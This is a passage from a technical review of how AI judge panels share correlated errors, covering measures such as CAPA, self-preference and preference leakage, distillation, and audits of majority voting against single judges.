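The judge gives the weaker model credit for 10 wrong answers that they share and denies it credit for 4 right answers where the judge is wrong, so the model gains 6 points. The stronger model gets credit for 4 wrong answers but loses credit for 14 right ones, so its score falls by 10 points and the gap between the models shrinks from 30 points to 14.

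The inflation depends on correlated errors. If the judge and the weaker model erred independently and picked their wrong answers at random from three options, both would be right on 48 questions and give the same wrong answer on about three. The judge would then score the model at about 51, which is too low.

On the real data, judges tended to overrate models less accurate than themselves and underrate more accurate ones. They often overrated models from their own developer the most. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend measuring a judge's errors separately for each model it evaluates, and Fiedler's comparisons of corrected scores also support this.

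### A similarity measure that corrects for accuracy

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure overlap differently. They subtract the agreement that the two models' accuracy alone would produce. Their measure, CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement), has the same form as Cohen's kappa:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

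The expected agreement is for two independent models that keep their own accuracies, a₁ and a₂, and spread their wrong answers evenly over the wrong options:

expected agreement = a₁ × a₂ + (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) ÷ (number of options − 1)

CAPA is 0 if two models agree as often as independent models would, and 1 if they always agree. The table compares it with Kim and colleagues' measure and with phi for three pairs of models. Every model answers 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly, so the expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04 ÷ 3, or 65.3%.

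| | Pair A | Pair B | Pair C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 72 | 64 | 72 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 9 | 3 | 4 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Only one right | 16 | 32 | 16 |
| **Agreement when both err** | **75%** | **75%** | **33%** |
| **CAPA** | **0.45** | **0.05** | **0.31** |
| **Phi** | **0.50** | **0** | **0.50** |

Kim and colleagues' measure has the same value for pairs A and B, although pair A shares 12 mistakes and pair B only the four expected by chance. It measures how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong, but not how often both are wrong. CAPA depends on both. Phi doesn't take into account which wrong answer each model chose, so it has the same value for pairs A and C.

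With yes-or-no labels, two models always agree when both are wrong, so their rate of agreement in those cases carries no information. With such labels, CAPA equals phi if the two models are equally accurate. Converting Kim and colleagues' high figures into an effective number of votes therefore also requires knowing how often the models err on the same questions.

CAPA depends on models' confidence when they give each option a probability. In that case, Goel and colleagues calculate agreement as the chance that two models would match if each drew its answer from its own probabilities. For example, a model that favors the right option on 80% of four-option questions could be compared with an exact copy of itself. If it gives its favored option a probability of 100%, CAPA is 1. If it gives that option 40% and each of the others 20%, CAPA is only 0.02, even though the two copies always favor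 the same answer.

### Judges that favor similar models

Goel and colleagues used CAPA to test whether judges prefer models that resemble them. They gave 39 models 8,707 hard questions, once with answer options and once without. Nine judges then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without seeing the correct answers. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge.

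One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, passed 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version, Qwen2.5-7B answered 41% of questions correctly and Llama-3.1-70B answered 51% correctly.

The scores a judge gave had an average correlation of 0.84 with the scored models' similarity to the judge. Part of this correlation is justified, because more accurate models deserve higher scores and also tend to be more similar to a capable judge. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. A judge from another company therefore isn't guaranteed to be neutral.

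This evidence is correlational. Goel and colleagues point out that a causal test would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable, which nobody yet knows how to do well.

### Overlapping training text

Researchers who find shared mistakes often suggest similar causes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. It proposes, but does not test, three explanations: overlapping training text, similar post-training (the tuning that turns a text predictor into an assistant) and a shared architecture. Some of the correlation could arise without these causes, because the study defines error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. For example, models that answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated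 errors.

Shared training text could plausibly cause shared mistakes. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a mathematical argument that models will err on arbitrary facts that are rare in their pretraining text, the text from which they first learn to predict words. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong before any post-training. Two models that learned from the same text would have trouble with the same people's birthdays. But they might give different wrong dates, so the argument explains errors on the same items better than it explains identical wrong answers.

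*Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of shared data by training pairs of small image and text models and varying the fraction of training examples that both models in a pair received. As this overlap grew, the models' internal representations of the same inputs became more similar in nearly every setting.

They also varied the task while keeping the data fixed. Two models trained on the same images of colored shapes and digits, but one might learn to name the shape and the other the digit. Models were more similar when their labels had more in common. Shared data and shared tasks can therefore each make models more alike. However, the experiment measured internal representations, and models with similar representations may still make different mistakes. The language models were also much smaller than the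 ones people use as judges.

Removing shared documents might not be enough to make models independent. Li, Vu and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trained on separate samples of the same kind of data were still similar. Two companies could train their models on entirely different web pages and still teach them the same popular misconception.

Most developers of commercial models don't disclose their training data, so nobody outside the companies can measure how much of it the models share. The claim that shared text causes a particular panel's shared mistakes is therefore an inference. It is reasonable, since many developers are known to use the same large web collections, but no study has trained full-sized judges on separate text and counted their shared mistakes.

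### Architecture and model family

Kim and colleagues found more agreement between models with the same architecture, but their comparison can't separate the effect of architecture from the effect of shared starting weights. Many models on the Hugging Face leaderboard are fine-tuned versions of another developer's model, so two models with the same architecture may also have started from the same trained weights.

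Goel and colleagues compared two models from one developer, both called Falcon, that differ in architecture. One is a transformer, like nearly all current language models, and the other uses an alternative design called Mamba. They compared both with Llama, a transformer of similar accuracy from another company. The table gives CAPA for the models before and after instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests:

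| Pair | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon transformer and Falcon Mamba | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Falcon transformer and Llama | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Falcon Mamba and Llama | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Goel and colleagues conclude that architecture may matter less than training data and fine-tuning, because the two Falcon models are quite similar despite their different designs. But the results are also consistent with architecture having a larger effect. Llama is less than half as similar to the Mamba model as it is to the Falcon transformer, and after tuning, the two transformers are the most similar pair even though they come from different companies. The comparison can't settle how much architecture matters, because it includes only one model that isn't a transformer, and that model's training may also have differed in other ways.

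The benefit of mixing model families also seems limited. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) studied how often two models accept the same false claim, using 15 open models from five families (*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*). Most of their comparisons took each model's verdict from a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity. With one type of probe, the average error correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 between them, but the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower between families (8.9%) than within them (9.8%). With another type of probe, that share was higher between families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%).

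The reason is that shared errors depend on accuracy as well as correlation. If two models have the same error rate e on false claims and an error correlation of ρ, they both accept a share of

e² + ρ × e × (1 − e)

Suppose each of two models accepts 20% of false claims. Lowering the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of false claims that both accept from 9.8% to 8.2%. Lowering both error rates to 15% while the correlation stays at 0.36 reduces that share to 6.8%. A more accurate model from the same family can therefore be a better second judge than a less accurate one from a different family.

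The lower correlation between families may partly reflect other differences between the models, such as size. When Gorbett and colleagues compared only models of similar size, the drop in correlation was no longer statistically clear, though few pairs remained. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which tested 15 small models on estimation questions, also found no clear difference between the correlation within families and the correlation between them.

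### Shared teachers and similar post-training

Distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher's outputs, is the cause with the best experimental evidence. Researchers can train the same student with different teachers, or with none, and compare the results.

*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a judge favors student models trained on its answers. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained copies of the same student model on each set of answers, then had the three teachers judge the students against each other.

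Suppose GPT-4o prefers its own student in 60% of comparisons, while Gemini prefers GPT-4o's student in only 40%. The average is 50%, so GPT-4o's figure is 20% above it. The leakage score is the average of this excess for each judge's own student. A judge's strictness or leniency alone doesn't produce a high score, because both judges evaluate each student.

The score for GPT-4o and Gemini was 23.6% when the student was a Mistral model. The researchers then changed how closely the judge was related to the student's teacher:

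| Judge's relationship to the teacher | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The teacher had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Another model from the same series | 8.9% |
| A model from an older series by the same company | 2.8% |

Preferences can therefore pass through two rounds of training with little loss. The effect isn't universal, since the scores for GPT-4o and Llama were close to zero. The training method also matters. The score fell to 5.2% when the student learned from the teacher's preferences between pairs of answers instead of copying its text.

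Style seems to explain a large part of the effect. In a later test with a newer Gemini judge, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini was 17.5%. Rewriting the answers to remove distinctive style reduced it to 9.0%, and removing distinctive formatting reduced it to 9.8%. Leakage was lowest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that teacher models pass on preferences, but weaker evidence that they pass on factual mistakes.

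Other experiments measure mistakes directly. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) trained small classifiers of particle-collision data with and without distillation from a teacher model. The distilled students moved towards the teacher's mistakes, even on some inputs where a student trained alone did better than the teacher. But distillation removed many more mistakes than it added. A student can therefore become more accurate while becoming more similar to its teacher, and accuracy alone would not reveal the loss of independence.

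*ErrOPD* (2026) planted mistakes in teacher language models and tested whether student models learned them. One teacher cut its lists of product codes short in 48% of samples. With one common training objective, its student did the same in 25% of samples after 42 training steps. Another teacher sometimes wrote a particular made-up code. Its student learned to depart from the real codes at that point, but didn't learn to write the same made-up code. So two students of that teacher might err on the same item and still give different answers. Whether a student learned a mistake depended on the training objective.

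These experiments show that a common teacher can cause shared mistakes, but not how often this happens among commercial judges. A company may train on another company's outputs without announcing it, and model-written text may also enter training data through the web.

The evidence on post-training in general is weaker. In the Falcon and Llama comparison, every pair became more similar after instruction tuning, in one case by a factor of four. Goel and colleagues suggest that developers may use similar instruction data. Comparing the same models before and after tuning is better than comparing unrelated models, but if tuning makes models more confident, it can raise CAPA without changing which answer any model prefers. A better experiment would tune the same base models on either the same instructions or different ones, and count the identical wrong answers in each case.

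### Convergence with capability

Both large studies found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those in its group from other developers. Average similarity rose with accuracy in all 14 subjects of one benchmark and in most tasks of another. It also rose when measured with a version of CAPA that ignores probabilities, so the models' confidence can't fully explain the increase.

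None of these studies varied capability alone. More accurate models are often newer and larger, and they may have been trained on more of the same text and more model-written text. Any of these differences could explain an apparent effect of capability on how much models' mistakes overlap.

Strong models may also share wrong answers because of how people write multiple-choice questions. Suppose a question has ten options. If two models know nothing about the topic and guess independently, they will choose the same wrong option 11% of the time when both err. Two stronger models may rule out seven of the wrong options, leaving the right answer and two tempting alternatives. When both err, they will choose the same wrong option half the time, even if they choose independently. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure and CAPA treat all wrong answers as equally likely, although some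 may be closer to correct. Errors in the answer key may also contribute to the trend.

Goel and colleagues checked whether question difficulty explains the trend. They grouped questions by how many models answered correctly and found that similarity was nearly constant across the groups, with a slight rise for the hardest questions. This is evidence against general difficulty as the explanation, but it doesn't rule out tempting wrong options, which can occur on questions of any difficulty.

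### Ambiguous items, wrong keys and test format

Ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys can also make unrelated models appear to err together, so it helps to check the items themselves.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* checked whether mistakes in the answer key explained the models' shared error. The 15 models estimated unfamiliar quantities, and the study measured error in powers of ten. The models' average errors on each item had a correlation of 0.83. Some items with extreme values inflated this figure, but it was still between 0.64 and 0.67 when the analysis limited their influence. An audit flagged 5.5% of the answers in the key as possible mistakes. Removing those items changed the shared error by only 5.3%, so wrong answers in the key were not its main source. According to the paper, similar training text and the properties or construction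 of the items could each still explain the rest.

The format of a test can also create patterns that look like shared ignorance. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Apart from overall skill, the strongest pattern came from a preference for certain answer letters. When Ali rotated the options, the pattern followed the letter, not the answer's content. Most of this pattern came from one very small model, Llama-3.2-1B, so letter preference probably explains little of the overlap between strong models. Rotating the options is still an easy way to check for letter preference, because a shared misconception should follow the answer when it moves to another letter.

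### Judges of a different design

If language models share mistakes because of how they reason and write, a judge that does neither might make different mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested this with two decision models, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. They compared both with GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 5,003 judgments that people had also made, drawn from nine datasets.

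Seven of the datasets used rating scales, for example for the grammar of a learner's essay. From each of these, Rao and Callison-Burch took the 12 mistakes about which a decision model was most confident, which gave 84 mistakes and 252 verdicts from the three language models. They then counted how often a language model gave the same wrong rating:

| Decision model | Same wrong rating | Expected if errors were independent |
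|---|---|---|
| Jev | 96.0% | 50.3% |
| Decider | 86.5% | 47.9% |

The expected rates are high because they allow for shared strictness. Suppose people gave an essay a 4 for grammar and Jev gave it a 3. Each language model's expected rate is how often it gives a 3 to other essays whose grammar people rated 4. A model that is generally one level too strict would often match Jev's mistake even if the two had nothing else in common, so its expected rate is high.

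More capable language models still made most of these mistakes. When Rao and Callison-Burch switched to each company's more expensive model, the language models repeated 94.8% of Jev's confident mistakes and 79.8% of the Decider's. For Google and DeepSeek, though, the more expensive model was also older.

The Decider's mistakes on ELLIPSE, the set of learner essays, were an exception, because the language models gave the same wrong rating as the Decider no more often than expected. Their errors were still hardly independent of the Decider's. All 36 of their verdicts were below the human rating, as the Decider's were, and 20 were even lower than the Decider's.

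These overlaps limit the value of combining the two kinds of judge. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated a system in which a decision model judged the items where its confidence was above a threshold and passed the rest to one of the three cheaper language models. Even when they chose the threshold on the test data, the system was never more than 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge. It often saved money, because the decision models were far cheaper than the language models.

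Some of the repeated mistakes may reflect questionable human labels rather than errors by the models. Several people had rated 72 of the items on which Jev was confidently wrong, and they disagreed with each other on 62 of them. The label for such an item is an average or majority that could easily have come out differently. Selecting a judge's most confident errors also tends to select items with questionable labels. Across all of Jev's mistakes, the overlap was smaller but still above the baseline on every rating-scale dataset, by 19 to 34 percentage points on six of them and by 9 on ELLIPSE.

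Rao and Callison-Burch list five explanations that their data can't separate:

- All the judges may read the criteria too literally.
- The human raters may have followed conventions that the criteria given to the models don't state.
- The judges may share assumptions from their training.
- The judges may be reluctant to give top ratings. On ELLIPSE, people gave one of the two highest ratings 36% of the time, while Jev and the three language models did so at most 4% of the time.
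- On items where the raters disagreed, the disagreement itself may explain the repeated errors.

The two kinds of judge may also be more alike than their outputs suggest. The Decider is a fine-tuned version of the language model Qwen3.8-27B, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol labelled an undisclosed number of its training examples. Sol is from the same model family as Luna, one of the three language models in the comparison. TypeSafe doesn't disclose Jev's training data, and the companies behind the three language models don't disclose theirs.

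Training a judge on a task's own labels may change its mistakes more than changing its output format does. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) compared the documents that different models misclassified in three sets of political texts. The large language models tended to misclassify the same documents, while RoBERTa, an older and smaller model fine-tuned for each task, misclassified different ones. The paper suggests that RoBERTa learned the boundaries between categories from the labelled examples, whereas the large models relied more on their existing assumptions. This fits the idea that unstated conventions cause some shared mistakes, but RoBERTa also differs from the large models in size, design and earlier training.

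Rao and Callison-Burch propose experiments to narrow down the cause. Showing the judges a sample essay for each rating would reveal whether they are strict because they don't know the rating conventions. Another experiment would give the same criteria to untrained people. If they made the same mistakes as the models, the criteria would be a more likely cause than anything the models share from their training.

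## Audits of working judge panels

The usual model judge in 2024 was OpenAI's GPT-4. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) proposed replacing GPT-4 with a panel of three smaller models from different companies: Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The panel cost about an eighth as much as GPT-4 Turbo.

In one set of tests, the judges saw a question, the correct answer and a model's answer, and marked the model's answer right or wrong. The panel's verdict was the majority vote. The table gives each judge's kappa with human annotators on three sets of questions:

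| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Panel of three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel did much better than GPT-4 on Natural Questions, but so did each of its members alone. The panel's kappa was at most 0.014 higher than its best member's, and on HotpotQA it was slightly lower than Haiku's. Much of the panel's lead over GPT-4 came from GPT-4's poor performance on this task. Telling GPT-4 not to "overthink" raised its kappa on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725.

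The better argument for the panel is that it came first or second on every dataset, while the best single judge varied. In a separate test, Verga and colleagues had the judges rank chatbots and compared the rankings with those of human users. The panel's ranking was closer to the users' ranking than GPT-4's or any panel member's was.

### Nine judges and the independence prediction

Kohli asked how much better a panel would be if its members erred independently. The nine judges included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. They labelled 1,000 items from each of the three datasets in ChaosNLI, where 100 people had labelled each item. In two of the datasets, MNLI and SNLI, the judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, AlphaNLI, the judge picks the more plausible of two explanations. The judges also compared 1,000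 pairs of answers from RewardBench.

For the inference datasets, Kohli calculated the independence prediction by simulation:

1. Sort the items into three equal groups by how much the 100 people disagreed.
2. For each judge, make a separate confusion matrix for each group.
3. For each item, draw a label for every judge at random, using the judge's own error rates for that group and that reference label.
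4. Take the majority of the nine drawn labels and check it against the reference label.
5. Repeat the draws 10,000 times and average the results.

The confusion matrices preserve each judge's habits, such as often confusing two particular labels.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number of votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Independence prediction | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |
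| Actual majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Shortfall, in points | 22.0 | 14.0 | 7.6 | 6.8 |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |

The abstract's shortfall of 8 to 22 points covers only the three inference datasets. The shortfall is smaller where the judges are more accurate because they have fewer errors to share. The prediction for MNLI is high partly because the task has three labels, so four correct votes out of nine can win if the wrong votes split. On yes-or-no items, nine independent judges with the same average accuracy, 67.5%, would reach a correct majority only 87% of the time.

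The judges were unanimous on 319 of the MNLI items and wrong on 29 of those, or 9.1%. If their errors were independent, the expected error rate would be about 0.02%. Unanimity was still informative, since the majority was right on only 63.1% of the other items.

### How far the shortfall can be trusted

Some of these errors may be defensible answers. For 22 of the 51 MNLI items that every judge got wrong, the reference label was a plurality chosen by fewer than half of the 100 people. Across all 51 items, an average of 35% of people chose the panel's answer.

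The judges may also have followed a different convention from the human annotators. In about half of the 51 cases, they wrongly answered "contradiction", which is the reference label for only 16.5% of items. Kohli's prompt named the three labels without defining them. Newer models don't seem to do better on this dataset. Li and colleagues tested 32 judges, including Claude Opus 5 and several GPT-5 models, on a similar MNLI sample, and the best matched the reference label on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for Kohli's best judge. If weak judges were the main cause of the errors, newer models should make fewer.

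But contested labels can't explain all of the correlation. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, the effective number of votes was still only 2.67. It was lowest on RewardBench, whose reference labels don't come from a divided crowd.

The control for difficulty is coarse because it treats all items within a group as equally hard, and it measures difficulty for people rather than models. Difficulty explained 6.8% of the shortfall on MNLI when items were split into three groups, and 13.5% when they were split into ten. With ten groups, it explained up to about a third of the shortfall on the other inference datasets.

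Kohli estimates that ten human annotators would provide 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, about twice as many as the nine models. This comparison favors people. Kohli simulated the human panels by drawing ten labels at random from each item's pool of 100, so each item effectively has a new panel of strangers. A working team with the same training and instructions might share more errors. The reference label also comes from the same pool, so when most people misread an item, their label counts as correct and a model that reads the item correctly is marked wrong.

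Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and raising the temperature to 0.5 did little to make the judges more independent, leaving the effective number of votes between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised their mean error correlation from 0.391 to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 69.2%. Kohli attributes this to shared reasoning amplifying shared errors. Reasoning may also have moved all the judges towards the same strict reading of the labels, but the experiment did not test this.

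Kohli picked the best single judge after comparing all nine with the reference labels, so luck could have added a point or two to the winner's score. That is much less than its 6.5-point lead over the panel on SNLI. A more serious problem is that someone without reference labels would not know which judge to pick. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best judge on SNLI and RewardBench, yet on MNLI it was right on 68.3% of items, below the panel's 72.0%. A panel is therefore a reasonable choice when nobody can test the judges first, but otherwise a validation sample may be a better use of the money than eight more judges.

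### Weighting the votes

Kohli also tried three alternatives to a simple majority. The Dawid-Skene method estimates each judge's error rates from the judges' labels alone. Accuracy weighting weights each judge's vote in proportion to its accuracy, and correlation weighting gives less weight to judges whose errors overlap with the others'. Both kinds of weighting need reference labels, which Kohli took from items other than those being scored.

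| Method | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Dawid-Skene | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
| Accuracy weighting | 72.2% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Correlation weighting | 72.4% | 78.4% | 86.2% | 94.1% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |

Dawid-Skene and accuracy weighting closed at most 11% of the gap between the majority vote's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges. Correlation weighting closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority vote on AlphaNLI. Kohli concludes that the problem lies in the correlated judges and that no better way of combining their votes can fix it.

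The table supports a narrower conclusion, because accuracy weighting could hardly have helped. On MNLI, the weights of the four most accurate judges add up to about 2.78, while those of the other five add up to 3.30. The weighted vote can therefore never overturn a five-to-four majority or let three judges outweigh four. It can only break ties, and the MNLI sample contained just 11.

Giving all the weight to the best judge closes 46% of the gap on SNLI, 33% on AlphaNLI and 41% on RewardBench. More unequal weights might therefore close more of the gap than these methods did, if there are enough reference labels to identify the best judges.

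### Three effective sizes for one panel

Li and colleagues used 32 judges from ten companies on the same three inference datasets. They calculated three effective sizes for the panel:

| What the size measures | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence of right-or-wrong errors | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Closeness to the split in human opinion | 2.3 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| Variety in the judges' deviations from people | 4.2 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

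The first row shows the effective number of votes, the measure Kohli used. This number stayed at about two when the panel more than tripled in size, with mostly newer models.

The second row compares the panel's votes with the whole distribution of human labels. Suppose that 60% of people choose "entailment" for an item, 30% "neutral" and 10% "contradiction". If a randomly chosen person labels the item, the expected squared distance between that one label and the human split is

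1 − (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²) = 0.54

With m people, the expected squared distance between their average and the split is 0.54 ÷ m. If all 32 judges answer "entailment", the panel's squared distance is

(1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.3)² + (0 − 0.1)² = 0.26

On this item, the panel is worth 0.54 ÷ 0.26, or about 2.1 people. Li and colleagues average both quantities over all items before dividing. Every judge in this example chose the most popular label, so a low value can result from judges agreeing too much to reflect the division among people, as well as from mistakes. That matters when predicting how many users will find a comment offensive, but much less when choosing one label.

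For the third row, Li and colleagues subtract the human shares from each judge's label. A judge that answers "neutral" to the item above deviates by −0.6, +0.7 and −0.1 on the three labels. They then measure how similar each pair of judges' deviations are across all items, on a scale that works like a correlation. They square these similarities, average them and put the average into the formula for the effective number of votes. Finally, they convert the result into the number of randomly chosen people whose labels would show the same variety. This conversion changes the result very little.

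Squaring the correlation accounts for part of the difference between the rows. If every pair of 32 judges has a correlation of 0.4, the ordinary formula gives 32 ÷ (1 + 31 × 0.4), or 2.4 votes. Replacing 0.4 with its square, 0.16, gives 5.4 votes.

A more varied panel can be further from human opinion. Li and colleagues construct an example with four judges and items on which people split evenly. One panel consists of two pairs of identical judges, with no correlation between the pairs, so the mean correlation and the mean squared correlation are both 1/3. In the other panel, every correlation is 0.5, which raises the mean to 0.5 but lowers the mean square to 0.25. The variety measure is 2 for the first panel and 2.3 for the second, yet the second panel's squared distance from the human split is 25% larger. The measure in the third row is therefore useful for spotting redundant judges, but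 it overstates how reliable the panel's average is.

All three sizes depend on the human labels, and most datasets have far fewer than 100 per item. When Li and colleagues estimated the human split from five labels per item, the variety measure fell from 4.2 to 3.4 on MNLI and from 6.5 to about 4.3 on the other two datasets, even though the judges' answers hadn't changed. With ten labels, it was 3.7 on MNLI and 5.1 on the other two. As with wrong reference labels, errors in the estimated split make the judges look more alike than they are.

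Adding more judges like the existing 32 would raise the second measure only slightly. It would level off at about 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7 on the three datasets, and the current panel already reaches at least 94% of those limits.

### Choosing panel members

Kohli found that choosing judges from different companies, as is usually advised, did not reliably produce low error correlations. The correlation was 0.437 between the two OpenAI judges and 0.435 between the two Meta judges, compared with an average of 0.389 for pairs from different companies. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined judges from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.603, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The correlation between Gemini and Llama 4 Scout was only 0.161. Two same-company pairs are too few to measure the effect of a shared developer precisely, but correlations between companies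 varied enough that it is worth measuring particular pairs.

Li and colleagues compared 2,000 random panels of nine judges with 2,000 panels that had at most one judge from each company. The restriction raised the median of the variety measure by about 0.1 on SNLI and AlphaNLI and had no effect on MNLI.

They then searched for better panels. Starting from the five or seven most accurate judges, they tried every panel they could make by swapping one or two members for others in the pool. Among the panels more accurate than the original, they picked the one with the most variety. They did this for the three inference datasets and for a set of online comments rated for toxicity, giving eight cases. In all eight, the new panel had 25% to 56% more variety and was 0.1 to 1.1 points more accurate.

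The largest gain in accuracy came from replacing two judges on a seven-judge panel for SNLI. Li and colleagues removed Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most accurate judge in the pool, and Qwen3.8-max, the fourth most accurate. They added Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, which ranked 30th and last, respectively. The panel's accuracy rose from 85.9% to 87.0%. The removed judges had made many of the same mistakes as the judges that stayed, so removing them did little harm.

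Li and colleagues chose and scored the panels on the same items, which weakens this result. They searched 3,645 panels of five and 6,475 panels of seven, and required the chosen panel to be more accurate than the starting one. With that many candidates, some will be more accurate by luck. In two of the eight cases, the gain was one item in 1,000.

Two of their checks also suggest caution. When they replaced six of the 32 models, the five most accurate judges on the MNLI sample formed the most accurate of all 201,376 possible panels of five. They also searched for panels with more variety than the full panel. On AlphaNLI, the median gain was 0.46 when they chose and evaluated panels on all the items, but 0.04 when they chose panels on half the items and evaluated them on the other half. Removing redundant judges is still sensible, but the choice of which to remove needs testing on new items.

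Donghwan Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, examined how often a vote beats the strongest voter. The models in this study answered questions themselves instead of judging answers, and Kim formed every possible group of three from pools of 20 to 30 models:

| Test | Groups of three | Vote beats the best member | With the best member chosen on other items |
|---|---|---|---|
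| MMLU-Pro (hard multiple choice) | 4,060 | 9.95% | 16.2% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 1,540 | 4.68% | 12.8% |
| MuSiQue (questions about documents) | 1,140 | 0.61% | 3.4% |

The last column is the fairer comparison, because in practice people must choose the best model before they see how it does on new items. Voting still lost or tied in most groups. In every group, at least one other member was right on some question that the best member got wrong, but the vote corrects the best member only if both of the others are right. The reverse case, where the best member was right and both of the others were wrong, was about three to four times more common.

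These percentages cover every combination, including many panels of one strong model and two weak ones, which few people would choose, so they are a poor estimate of how often a carefully built panel would win.

Kim also tested whether common measures of diversity help to pick good groups of models. One such measure is the share of questions that at least one of two models gets wrong. If the models err independently, this share is 19% (1 − 0.9²) when each is right 90% of the time and 64% when each is right 60% of the time. The weaker pair looks more than three times as diverse, although its errors are no more independent. In Kim's data, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.97 to 0.99 with the models' average error rate, so it mostly identified weak models.

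After controlling for the accuracy of the best member and the average member, groups gained less from voting if their members were often wrong together. The association was clear on the two multiple-choice tests and uncertain on MuSiQue. Part of it is simple arithmetic. A vote of three fails when at least two members are wrong, so

share of failed votes = 3 × (average share that two members both get wrong) − 2 × (share that all three get wrong)

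Kim recommends first measuring each model's accuracy, then looking for complementary mistakes only among models of similar accuracy, and finally testing the panel's vote against the best single model on new items.

### False consensus

A panel's unanimous verdict matters most when a system accepts it without further checks. Zhou and Lin (2026) studied this in *JuryProbe*, using three small open models from Meta, Alibaba and Google to judge factual claims without access to any source. They took true claims from the fact-checking dataset FEVER and corrupted some by changing a number or replacing a name.

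The judges' errors on the corrupted claims had a correlation of 0.40 for numbers and 0.37 for names. Zhou and Lin then looked only at corruptions that a stronger model, GPT-4o, could detect. All three judges accepted 15.9% of the claims with a false number, compared with about 5% if their errors were independent. For false names, they accepted 3.1%, compared with an expected 0.2%. Unanimous acceptance was 18 times the expected rate for names and only three times for numbers, but it was five times as common for numbers. The ratio to the expected rate measures how strongly the errors depend on each other, but the harm they do depends on how often all three judges are wrong together.

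In tests on all the claims, including corruptions that GPT-4o missed, the panel unanimously accepted 27.3% of true claims about numbers and 20.1% of false ones. For claims about names, it unanimously accepted 39.4% of true ones and 3.5% of false ones. If half of the claims of each type are true, a unanimously accepted claim is true only 58% of the time for numbers, compared with 92% for names.

On 190 false scientific claims, a panel of larger models, with 27 to 72 billion parameters, was unanimously wrong about 21, while the panel of smaller models was unanimously wrong about 10. Checking only the claims on which judges disagree would miss all of these errors.

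Giving the judges a trusted source helped much more. The small panel no longer unanimously accepted any of the corrupted numbers or names, or any of the 190 scientific claims. The corrupted FEVER claims were an easy test because the source directly contradicted each one, but the scientific abstracts had not been written with these claims in mind. When the panel used a basic search engine instead of a trusted source, its majority still accepted only about 2% of false scientific claims, down from 21%, but it also accepted only about 30% of true claims, down from 60%.

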